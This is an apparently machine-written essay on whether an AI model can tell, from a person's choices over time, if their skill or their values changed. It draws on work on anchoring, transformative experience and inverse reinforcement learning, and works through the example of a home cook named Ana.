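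Researchers dispute how far to trust these results. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the experiments and reported that the effect did not replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old. A later meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, gathered 2,603 effects of starting numbers on people's judgments in general. The average effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but there were signs that it was smaller or even absent when the number was random, as a social security number is. The keyboard result is therefore probably a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

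The arbitrary numbers also affected amounts much more than rankings. After one of the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues had people rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The starting number had changed how much people charged to listen to the noise, but it had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. An assistant mostly needs Ana's rankings. Whether she likes stew better than stir-fry may well be a settled fact about her, even if there is no settled fact about how many hours a stew is worth to her.

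Rankings are not completely reliable, though. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same three researchers, argues that people may not even know whether a familiar experience is pleasant. Students who were first asked about paying to hear a poetry reading were more willing to attend it for free than students who were first asked about being paid to attend.

An assistant would read Ana's record differently depending on whether she discovered a liking for stews or constructed one. If she discovered it, she already had the liking in January and her choices then misrepresented it, whereas if she constructed it in April, it didn't exist in January. In principle, an experimenter could tell these apart by giving many people different starting points and checking whether their tastes converge with experience, but Ana has had only one starting point.

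### Values that a person works to acquire

The economic experiments use mugs, keyboards and baseball tickets, which are not central to anyone's life. Two philosophers discuss larger changes. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person something they could not have learned any other way, such as how durian, a strong-smelling fruit, tastes. Some of these experiences, such as having a first child, can also change what the person cares about most.

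Paul argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual rational way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for them and weighing it by its probability. Someone who has never had the experience cannot know what it would be like, so they cannot make that estimate. If the experience will also change their values, they must decide whether to judge it by their current values or their later ones. Paul suggests that a person can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out who they would become. An assistant advising them must also decide which values to judge by, and that question needs separate treatment.

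Paul's argument implies that for some experiences, a person has no well-founded V (the worth of a success in the choice model) beforehand. Stew is probably not such an experience, but a life in music might be. When Leo avoids Schoenberg in September, a model that fits a low V to his choices assigns a number to something he can't yet judge.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually change their values by working at it, often for years, rather than in a leap of this kind. An aspirant, in Callard's sense, is trying to acquire a value that they only partly grasp. One of the book's examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate music. A student who wants a good grade is ambitious rather than aspiring, because they already understand what a good grade is worth.

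An aspirant must see something good in the music to have a reason to take the class, but they can't yet see everything good in it, or they wouldn't need the class. Callard says they act on a proleptic reason, one that looks ahead. Leo practices Schoenberg for the sake of a value he cannot yet fully see. When that isn't enough, he relies on a more immediate reason, perhaps his admiration for his teacher, while knowing that it only stands in for the value of the music.

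Stigler and Becker would say that Leo is getting better at producing something he always wanted. On Callard's account, he is only now learning to want it, so learning and value change are a single process in cases like his.

### Is the distinction confused?

A critic could go further than Callard and argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a person's skill or values changed. The argument would run like this:

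1. Nobody fully values a difficult work without grasping what is good in it.
2. Grasping what is good in it is a skill, which grows with practice.
3. So coming to value the work and becoming skilled at it are one process.
4. If they are one process, there is no fact about which of the two changed.
5. The changes that an assistant sees over months are generally of this kind.
6. So the distinction between growing skill and changing values is confused.

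Premise 1 is plausible for Schoenberg, but much less so for values in general. A person can give up meat after a single visit to a slaughterhouse, without training their palate. People also care about things they barely understand, such as a language their grandparents spoke but they don't. Callard could answer that such caring is still incomplete, and the premise does include the word "fully". Even so, the argument applies only to values that take long practice to appreciate.

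Premises 2 and 3 depend on what "grasping" means. If it means hearing how the piece works, then it is a skill a teacher can test, but that skill and valuing the piece don't always go together. A tired professor may hear every detail and no longer care whether anyone plays the piece again, and a beginner may be devoted to music they can hardly follow. Hearing how the piece works may be necessary for valuing it fully, but it isn't the same thing. The critic could reply that the professor no longer grasps what is good in the piece, precisely because they no longer care. But then "grasping" includes caring, and premise 2 is no longer true, since caring isn't a skill that practice reliably improves. The argument works only if "grasping" has the narrow meaning in premise 2 and the wide one in premise 3.

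Even if premise 3 holds, premise 4 doesn't follow from it, because one process can have two results. A summer of rowing makes a person both stronger and more tanned, but these are different changes. If Leo spends a year on Schoenberg, we can ask separately how much better he hears the music and how much more he cares about it, even if the same practice produced both.

Premise 5 is the weakest, because some cases are clear even if others are mixed. When Ana learns to stop a sauce from splitting, she still wants what she wanted before, a smooth sauce. If she gives up meat on principle, her values change overnight but her skill doesn't. She may even cook less competently for a while, since much of what she knew was about meat. An assistant will see many clear changes like these, and it can classify them correctly or incorrectly.

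The point still holds, more narrowly, for people who are partway through a change, as Leo is in January. He practices Schoenberg every day, gets little pleasure from it, and can't yet explain what he is looking for. It would be wrong to conclude from his lack of enjoyment that the practice is a mistake, or from his hours of practice that he already loves the music. An assistant that swapped Schoenberg for pieces he enjoys would serve his present taste but undermine a project he chose for himself. He still needs a beginner's help with the notes, in pursuit of a value that his past choices can't show.

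## Why choices alone do not settle the question

Leo's ear and his love of Schoenberg are hard to tell apart because they grew together. But even when only skill or only value has changed, a person's choices may not show which. A simple numerical example using the choice model shows why.

### Three readings of Ana's record

Suppose Ana picked the slow dish, a stew, 7% of the time in January and 80% in August. Suppose also that β is 1 and that c, the value of the quick dish, is 5.

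On the skill reading, a successful stew was worth 8 to her all along, and her chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.8. In January a stew was worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to her on average, which is 2.6 less than the quick dish, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(2.6)), or 7%. In August a stew was worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than the quick dish, so the formula gives 80%.

On the value reading, Ana could already make a good stew in January. Her chance of success was 0.8 in both months, but the worth of a success rose from 3 to 8. A stew was worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in January and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 in August. These products are the same as before, so the formula again gives 7% and 80%.

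The match is exact, because only the product pV affects Ana's choices, so no number of dinners would reveal a difference.

| Reading | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: she learned to make stew | p = 0.3, V = 8 | p = 0.8, V = 8 |
| Value: she came to care about stew | p = 0.8, V = 3 | p = 0.8, V = 8 |
| Keen beginner: she cares far more but still can't make it | p = 0.3, V = 8 | p = 0.3, V = 21.3 |
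| Worth of a stew (pV) on every reading | 2.4 | 6.4 |

On both the skill and value readings, Ana in August succeeds eight times in ten and a success is worth 8 to her, so an assistant that only has to plan tonight's dinner can treat the readings alike. They differ on whether cooking lessons would have helped her in January. On the skill reading, lessons would have given her a dinner worth 6.4 instead of one worth 5. On the value reading, lessons would have been useless, because even a stew that never failed would have been worth only 3 to her.

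The keen-beginner reading is the worrying one because it differs from the other two about the present. Under this reading, Ana still fails seven times in ten, but a success is now worth about 21.3 to her, so the expected value of a stew is again 0.3 × 21.3, or about 6.4. A good tip that raised the chance of success by 0.1 would be worth 0.8 per stew to the competent cook and 2.1 to the keen beginner, so the keen beginner would lose more if the assistant mistook her new choices for mastery.

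Choices do set a lower limit on V. Since p can't exceed 1, a success must be worth at least 6.4 to Ana in August, but any higher value also fits her choices for some p.

All of this assumes that c is known, which it may not be. If a stew was worth 2.4 to Ana throughout, but the value of the quick dish fell from 5 to 1 because she no longer needed to hurry, her share of slow dishes would still rise from 7% to 80%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring why people choose their routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can absorb constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out.

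### More months do not help

Ana's choices in the months in between don't separate the two readings either. Suppose that in April she picked slow dishes half the time, so a stew was worth 5 to her. Either her chance of success, p, had reached 0.625 (the skill reading), or the worth of a success, V, had reached 6.25 (the value reading). For any path p takes over the year on the skill reading, the value reading predicts the same choices if V is always ten times that p.

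Each month adds one new share of slow dishes but two new unknowns. After a year the assistant has 12 numbers from which to work out 24 unknowns, and a second year doubles both. The shape of the curve doesn't settle the question either. If Ana's share of slow dishes climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, the cause could be practice or a growing liking, since both can follow that pattern.

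The record is more useful if one of the two quantities is constant. If the assistant could assume that V stayed the same all year, it could infer that Ana's chance of success had grown by a factor of about 2.7, but not whether it had risen from 0.3 to 0.8 or from 0.15 to 0.4.

Decision theorists have long known of a similar problem, in which the unknown is a person's beliefs rather than their skill. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralyzed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An observer tries to infer this probability from the bets she accepts. But money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will accept the same bets on his recovery as a stranger who thinks the chance is 25%. Leonard Savage, who helped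 found modern decision theory, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

A wrong split between belief and utility predicts the same bets as the right one, so some theorists have replied that this isn't a problem. Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for other purposes, as when an investor asks what a property expert really expects of house prices. An assistant is in the investor's position, because it could use any of the readings to predict what Ana will pick tomorrow but needs the true one to help her.

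### Planners and rewards

The readings so far assume that the choice model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be inferred without that assumption. In their model, a planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer must then work out which planner and reward function produced it.

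Any reward function will fit. Suppose, absurdly, that what Ana wants most in life is to waste onions. One possible planner ignores whatever reward function it receives and always returns Ana's actual policy. With that planner, a passion for wasting onions is consistent with everything she does. The proof is no longer than that. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that they call degenerate:

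- Ana wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behavior anyway.
- Ana wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and she plans perfectly. If she burned the onions, she wanted burnt onions.
- Ana hates everything she does. Each action she takes earns −1, every other action earns 0, and she reliably picks the worst option.

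Nobody believes any of these. The usual way to get rid of silly explanations that fit the data is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument that this fails runs as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
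2. Given the policy, a short program builds each degenerate pair. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgment about what the person wants and where they go wrong, contains a lot of information that the policy does not. So it is more complex.
4. A preference for simplicity therefore favors a degenerate pair over the reasonable one.

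The claims about short programs depend on the programming language. In a rigged language, the single character "0" could stand for the right answer, which would make it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as finding the action with the highest reward, take little code. This restriction seems fair because ordinary languages meet it, and nobody could rig a language in favor of the right answer without already knowing that answer.

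The claim that a reasonable pair is complex is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of a person must specify the size of each bias. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, it would have to explain why the numbers affected bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but they don't prove it. Perhaps Ana's brain contains something like a set of wants and a procedure for pursuing them, and the shortest program for her behavior uses both. The reasonable pair would then be nearly as simple as the policy. Even so, it would only be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, so simplicity couldn't single it out as the right answer.

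Another argument doesn't need the conjecture. Starting from the correct pair of values and planner, we can reverse everything Ana wants and also reverse her planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair fits her choices just as well, and it takes hardly any more code. Simplicity is therefore not enough to determine whether Ana likes good food or hates it.

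Simplicity does not help us choose among the three readings in the table either, since each changes a single number between January and August. It would count against a mixed reading, in which p rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and V from 6 to 8, but that reading also fits the choices and may well be true, since skill and enthusiasm often grow together.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as what a roughly sensible person is like. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and think a machine needs them too. Asking Ana doesn't get around the theorem, because her answers are also part of her behavior. Her answers help only if the assistant assumes she knows what she wants and tends to say so. That assumption is usually sensible, but the assistant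 can't derive it from her choices.

### Good planners are ambiguous too

Economists run into the same problem even though they usually rule out such strange planners and assume that people plan well. They study repeated choices with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks from a few options while considering how today's choice affects later ones. As in the economists' version of Ana's formula, the person makes no mistakes, and any apparent randomness comes from influences that the analyst can't see.

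In 1994 the economist John Rust showed that models that infer what people want from their choices over time are not identified in general, meaning that different wants can explain the same choices. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what analysts have to settle before they can infer a person's wants: how much the person cares about the future, how the unseen influences on their choices vary, and what one of the options is worth to them now and later. For each way of settling these, exactly one set of wants fits the data, and it fits perfectly, so a good fit is no reason to think that the analysts settled them correctly.

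Ana chose slow dishes half the time in April, and that record has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps she thinks only about tonight, and a stew is worth 5 to her, the same as the quick dish. Or perhaps a stew is worth only 3 tonight, and she values the practice at 2 because it will improve her later dinners. In general, Magnac and Thesmar note, any choices that fit a model of a person who looks ahead also fit a model of a person who doesn't. An offer by the assistant to do the difficult steps would please Ana if she just wants dinner, but it would defeat her purpose if she is practicing.

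The number of unknowns grows quickly, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula for counting them. If Ana chooses between two dishes on ten kinds of evening, her record supplies 10 choice probabilities, but the model has 211 unknowns: 10 for what she wants, 1 for how much she cares about the future, and 200 for what she believes each choice will lead to. Economists often remove the 200 by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That is a poor assumption for someone learning to cook, because beginners often misjudge what they can do.

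Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial way to fit the choices perfectly, by setting the reward for each option equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. For Ana in August, that gives −0.22 for slow dishes and −1.61 for quick ones. If those were her true rewards, she would choose exactly as she does. This solution closely resembles the degenerate pair in which Ana wants whatever she does, and it arises here even though the model assumes a perfectly sensible person.

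Watching people in different conditions can help, since reward functions that fit equally well in one environment may predict different behavior in another. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover a person's rewards, apart from a constant. But the proof applies only to a person who plans well in both environments and wants the same things in both. January and August are different environments for Ana, but the assistant can't assume her wants stayed the same, because that is what it is trying to find out.

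### Borrowing from other people and tasks

The main reply is that the assistant can use what it learns about one task or person to interpret another, if it can assume that a person's planning has something in common across tasks or that different people resemble each other. Suppose it knows that a successful stew is worth 8 to Ana in August. Her choices then imply that p is 0.8. If roasts are as difficult for her as stews, it can use the same p to work out what a roast is worth to her.

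Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They accepted the impossibility result and added assumptions to get around it. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

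The study used 12 simulated agents instead of people. They moved around small grids where some squares were good to reach and others were bad. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the 12 also made their choices with some randomness. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the agent wanted. They then measured how much of the best possible reward someone would earn by acting on those inferred wants.

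Averaged over the 12 agents, the method earned 89.5% when it was given the wants in some tasks and 86.4% when it started from near-optimal planning. Assuming that every agent was perfect earned 67.0%, and assuming that they all followed the Boltzmann formula, as in Ana's choice model, earned 79.7%. So the added assumptions worked, at least in simulation. But when the researchers removed the near-optimal start from the second version, it earned only 2.6%.

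That version was the least accurate about what the agents wanted but the best at predicting what they did. For the agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. A company that checks its assistant's model of Ana only by how well it predicts her next choice could therefore be badly misled about what she wants.

The same experiments show how much harm wrong assumptions can do. When an agent's only fault was random noise, the researchers recovered 90.7% of the possible reward by assuming noise, but only 8.5% by assuming that the agent was perfect. An observer who believes that someone never slips has to treat every slip as a sign of what they want. The opposite mistake did much less harm. The researchers recovered 73.9% when they treated a perfect agent as noisy, compared with 87.3% when they made the correct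 assumption. If that carries over to people, an assistant should err on the side of expecting slips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that no realistic model of human behavior will be free of error, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred wants.

The assumption of a shared planner is especially risky for a person who changes over time. Shah and colleagues call it very strong even across tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Applied across months, it presupposes part of what the assistant is trying to find out. If the assistant assumes that Ana plans and cooks in August as she did in January, it has to attribute any change in her choices to her wants. If it instead assumes that her wants are constant, it has to attribute the change to skill.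 And if it takes V to be 8 when Ana is the keen beginner, it will conclude that she succeeds eight times in ten, when she succeeds only three times in ten.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes these trade-offs more explicit. It combines the behavior of several imperfect people who share a goal. Someone has to supply a limit on how far from optimal each person is. The method then finds all the reward functions compatible with each person's limit and keeps those that fit everyone. This gives a range instead of a single answer, which may be all the evidence supports in Ana's case too. If the assistant knew only that she succeeds at least half the time in August, it could conclude that a success is worth between 6.4 and 12.8 to her, which would be enough to rule out the keen beginner.

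In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate a player's preferences together with the flaws in its decision-making. The players are language models in three games about shared resources, each player given one of 24 instructions about what to care about. The method assumes that a player can care about its own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment, and that it can go wrong in a few specified ways, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating its last move. Estimating preferences and flaws together improved predictions, and a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. The inferred preferences matched the instructions in most respects.

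That last check is the most useful part because, as the grid experiments showed, predicting choices proves little by itself about what people want. But the researchers could do it only because they had told the players what to care about and kept each player's instructions fixed. An assistant has no such instructions to compare with its picture of Ana, and her wants may be changing while it observes her.

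### What can break the tie

Each of the following adds something that a record of choices lacks:

- A known goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that could infer what servers believed about their chances, because it was safe to assume that they wanted to win.
- A limit on how skill can change. The assistant might assume that Ana is improving, or that she is about as skilled as similar cooks.
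- A limit on how wants can change. It might assume that they stay fixed for a few weeks at a time, or that they change gradually.
- An event that affects only one of the two. A better oven raises Ana's chance of success without making her like stew any more. Economists call the assumption behind this an exclusion restriction, and *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) uses a restriction of this kind to narrow down how much people care about the future.
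- Results as well as choices. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) gives the example of an employer who keeps hiring the same sort of candidate. An analyst who also sees whether the work succeeded can tell a mistaken belief about the candidates from a simple liking for them.
- Ana's own account, provided that she knows the answer and is willing to give it.

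## Inferring goals from a person who is still learning

Mistakes can help an observer work out what a person wants. An expert cook repeats what works, so someone watching her never sees the alternatives she rejects. A learner tries those alternatives, and when she drops one and keeps another, she shows which worked better for her. Several methods infer a goal from corrections like these, but most assume that the goal stays the same, so an observer who uses them can mistake a change of goal for learning.

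### How improvement reveals a goal

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with an example of two friends. Alice learns a traditional Japanese board game by playing her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches and wants to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves, so that he can play better than either of them. Copying Alice would only make him as good as she is, but if he knew the aim, he could practice on his own.

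Bob makes two assumptions. Alice has a fixed reward function, and her policy gets better by that reward function while he watches. To get from improvement to a goal, he also needs a theory of how she improves. Jacq and colleagues use one called soft policy improvement, which works as follows:

1. For each action a in each situation s, the learner works out how well things would go if she took that action now and then carried on with her old policy, π₁. This value is Q₁(s, a).
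2. She adopts a new policy, π₂, that favors the actions with high values: π₂(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q₁(s, a)/α).

This is the choice model again, with Q₁ in place of the worth of a dish and 1/α (alpha) in place of β. A larger α makes her behavior more random. In the theory, she also gets a bonus for varying her behavior, and α sets the size of that bonus.

Bob can run the second step backwards. Taking logarithms gives

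α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) − a number that depends only on the situation

so Alice's new probabilities show how she rated each action. But Q₁ combines the immediate reward with everything she expected to follow, and Bob wants the reward alone. He can remove the future part if he knows her old policy and how each action leads from one situation to the next. The theorem gives the result:

r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁‖π₂)]

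Here γ (gamma) is the weight she puts on the future, from 0 to 1, and E is an average over the situations that might come next. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much her old and new policies differ in those situations, and is zero if they are identical.

The recovered reward function may differ from the true one, but only in ways that leave the best policy the same. For example, an observer might wrongly think that Ana enjoys having a hot pan and dislikes heating it just as much. His two errors would cancel, so he would still give her good advice. If someone else started heating the pan for her, the errors would no longer cancel. Jacq and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards may mislead once actions start to have different results.

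They first tested the theorem in a small grid world where most squares carried a penalty and one corner carried a reward of 10. The learner began by moving at random, which scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. The observer knew both policies exactly and used them to recover a reward function. An agent trained on that function scored 5.68, the highest possible.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 sampled moves after each improvement. It also assumed an α of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, and most of the learners did not improve in the way it assumed.

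| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning, a standard form of trial and error | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps toward the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners and slightly worse than the Q-learner, though that gap is smaller than the variation between runs. So the method can work even when its theory of learning is partly wrong.

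It also worked for three of four simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed performance and 1 is its last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 for those three. For the fourth, a hopping robot, it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first performance. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. Similarly, if a beginner's attempts to cook dinner keep ending in takeout, an assistant could conclude that the beginner intended to order takeout.

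### When a new goal looks like progress

In the choice model, each of Ana's dinners stands alone. With no future to consider, γ is zero and the theorem's formula shrinks to

r(a) = α ln π₂(a)

January's policy, π₁, no longer appears in the formula. If α is 1 and Ana picks slow dishes 80% of the time in August, the formula gives −0.22 for slow dishes and −1.61 for quick ones, whatever she did in January. The trivial solution that Rawat and Rust describe gives the same numbers. But an observer who assumes that Ana has been learning would also believe that she wanted slow dishes in January.

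It takes only a few lines to prove that a switch of goals can always pass for learning in this setting:

1. Take any two policies that give every option some chance. They may come from different goals. Perhaps Ana was a fully competent cook in both months, and wanted quick dishes in January and slow ones in August.
2. Let the reward for each option be α ln π₂(a).
3. A learner with those rewards who makes one soft improvement arrives exactly at π₂, wherever she started.
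4. So both policies fit a learner who had one goal all along.

The observer can't catch the error by checking whether Ana's policy improved, because the later policy always looks more competent. Jacq and colleagues score a policy by its average reward plus the bonus for variety. With the rewards from step 2, the later policy always scores 0 and every other policy scores less. Ana's January policy scores −1.26. If her record had run the other way, from 80% slow dishes to 7%, the 7% policy would score 0 and the 80% policy −1.64.

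The problem remains in longer tasks. The full formula uses the earlier policy, but it produces a suitable reward function for any two policies that give every action a nonzero probability. If the learner had only one goal, the theorem identifies it, but two policies aren't enough to tell whether she did.

A third period lets the observer check whether a single goal explains Ana's choices. Suppose she picked slow dishes 7% of the time in January, 50% in April and 80% in August. From January and April, he would infer that she values slow and quick dishes equally. From April and August, he would infer that she values slow ones more, by 1.39. Under the theory, a single goal can't produce both results. The algorithm that Jacq and colleagues use for sampled behavior finds the reward function that best fits all the steps together. A poor fit would be a warning, but it wouldn't identify the cause.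 Ana's goal may have changed, or she may just learn more gradually than the theory allows.

A full reversal is harder to explain as growing competence. Suppose Ana is back to 7% in December. If going from 7% to 80% was an improvement by some fixed standard, going back to 7% was a loss by the same standard. A partial reversal is weaker evidence of changed values because of the bonus for variety. If Ana ended up at 30%, she may have overshot. Someone whose ideal is an even mix of quick and slow dishes gets closer to it by going from 7% to 80%, and closer again by going from 80% to 30%.

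A full reversal in Ana's behavior rules out steady improvement toward one goal, so an observer can't treat every change as progress. It doesn't show that her goal changed, because she may have got out of practice or be short of time again.

### Learners who sometimes get worse

People don't improve at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) therefore assumes only that the learner adjusts her behavior in the direction that raises her expected reward most steeply. A step that is too large can still lower that reward. The paper describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which for a dinner might be flavor, effort and cost. The observer looks for the weights that best predict how the learner's behavior changes from one step to the next.

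In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, the new method recovered the reward weights for four types of learner, including some that didn't follow the learning rule it assumes. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for one of the four and needed more learning steps for two others. The new method also found a good reward function for the hopping robot.

When Ramponi and colleagues could measure the direction of change accurately, they needed only one learning step to infer the learner's goal. But a single step can't show a later reversal that might expose a mistake. An observer using this method can also still mistake a change in values for learning. If Ana's share of slow dishes rises, the observer infers that slow dishes were the better choice for her all along. The observer now takes her January choices into account, but only as her starting point.

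In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a neural network, rather than a list of known features, to represent the reward function. Because a learner who keeps changing follows each policy only briefly, there is little data on any one policy, so they group 15 consecutive attempts and treat them as if they came from the same policy. On a seven-by-seven grid, agents trained on the recovered reward function averaged 57.8, about the same as the 57.5 for the true one.

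Sivakumar and colleagues could infer the general shape of the reward function from the first 750 of 5,000 attempts. A beginner can therefore reveal a goal long before reaching it, but 750 dinners is about two years of cooking. The method also requires knowing how fast the person learns, and nobody knows this about Ana. Bundle size is a compromise, because a small bundle holds little evidence and a large one mixes different policies. An assistant that summarizes Ana's cooking month by month makes the same compromise.

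*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a very weak assumption about the learner, which is that the average gap in value between her choices and the best option shrinks to zero over time. For one-off choices, an observer can then find her favorite option by a crude method, guessing that it is whatever she chose last. In total, his guesses will be almost as good as her own choices.

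But the observer can't count on learning anything else about her preferences. Suppose Ana makes stew every night. She may love stew and care for nothing else, or she may like every dish equally and have settled on stew. She has no shortfall in either case, so he can't tell which is true, however long he watches. The difference would matter if the shop ran out of stewing beef and she had to make something else.

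Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner estimates how good each option is, that her estimates approach the truth, and that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β. The observer then only needs to count how often she has picked each option since the beginning. As the record grows, her early mistakes make up less of it, and the observer's errors shrink.

That works only if there is one truth for her estimates to approach. Suppose what Ana wanted changed suddenly, so that she picked slow dishes 7% of the time for six months and 80% for the next six. The average is 43.5%, which implies that she mildly preferred quick dishes, when in fact she strongly preferred them for the first six months and then preferred slow ones.

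### People who are still finding out

A person may also be learning what works, or what she likes. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to reconstruct how someone's beliefs changed over time. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options with visible features, sees how each choice turns out, and revises her beliefs about which features matter. The observer sees the options and the choices, but not how satisfied the person was with the results.

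Hüyük and colleagues applied this to liver transplants in the United States, where someone has to match each available liver with a patient on the waiting list. From records of patients who registered between 1995 and 2020, they estimated how much weight these decisions gave to eight features. In 2000, two blood tests had the least weight: INR, which measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine, which reflects how well the kidneys work. The weight given to both rose over the following years, fell somewhat toward the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015.

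The changes match events that the researchers had not given the algorithm. In 2002, a new score for ranking patients relied heavily on these two tests. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions to the score, and in 2015 a new rule capped them.

An observer who assumed steady improvement toward one goal could not explain this reversal. But "belief" doesn't quite fit what changed around 2009. Doctors still knew that kidneys matter. The rules about whom to favor had changed, and the new rules may have reflected new evidence, new priorities or both. Hüyük and colleagues write that they don't claim their method identifies anyone's real intentions, only that it gives an interpretable account of how people are effectively behaving.

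They also ran simulations in which they knew the true reward, with seven kinds of decision-maker, including one who learns and then partly forgets. One rival method assumed that later choices were better than earlier ones. Its estimates of the reward were about three times as far off as simply guessing that every feature matters equally. Later patients may be sicker, just as Ana's later dishes were harder, and then the results are worse however good the decisions have become.

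For every kind of decision-maker, cutting the record into five or ten periods and analyzing each one separately gave worse estimates of the person's beliefs than assuming that nothing had ever changed. Each period had too little data, and the analysis ignored the data from neighboring periods. The methods that did best let beliefs change but linked the beliefs at each moment to those at the moment before. By analogy, an assistant that wiped Ana's profile every month to keep it fresh might well understand her less than one that never updated it.

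In all of this work the observer only watches, whereas Ana's assistant also makes suggestions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies that situation, with a robot helping someone who is still finding out what they like. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the person learns only by trying them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the paper the closest work to their own, but note that its results are about how to help the person, not how to infer what they want.

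An assistant has to make good suggestions and also learn what the person likes, and these aims can conflict. If it always suggests the dish that Ana has liked best so far, she will have some good dinners but learn little about the rest of the menu. Her record will then show a steady taste, partly because the assistant kept suggesting the same dish. Occasional unfamiliar suggestions would teach them both more, but would lead to some bad dinners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open question how much an observer could gain by acting through the learner instead of only watching.

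### Models in which wants change

Neuroscientists who study animals have tended to make the opposite assumption. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analyzed mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. Ten thirsty mice could find water at one spot, and ten mice that were not thirsty had no water in their maze. Their model describes what a mouse wants as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a reward. The weights drift slowly over time.

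For the thirsty mice, the researchers found one map centered on the water and one centered on home. Water mattered most at the start of a trip, but after about six seconds home mattered more. The model predicted unseen trips much better than models with fixed rewards did.

Mice also have to learn a maze, but Ashwood and colleagues' model assumes an animal that already knows its way around. They were not studying learning, and they counted it as an advantage that the clustering algorithm they used to select similar trips happened to exclude roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. If an assistant applied such a model to Ana's whole year, the estimated advantage of slow dishes would rise from −2.6 to 1.4, and the model could not represent the fact that her stews had stopped failing.

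The model also has no separate term for choice consistency, so steadier choices raise its reward estimates. Suppose Ana's wants stay as they are in August but her β rises from 1 to 2, so that she picks slow dishes 94% of the time instead of 80%. The model's estimate of how attractive slow dishes are to her would double, although she had only become more reliable at picking what she already preferred.

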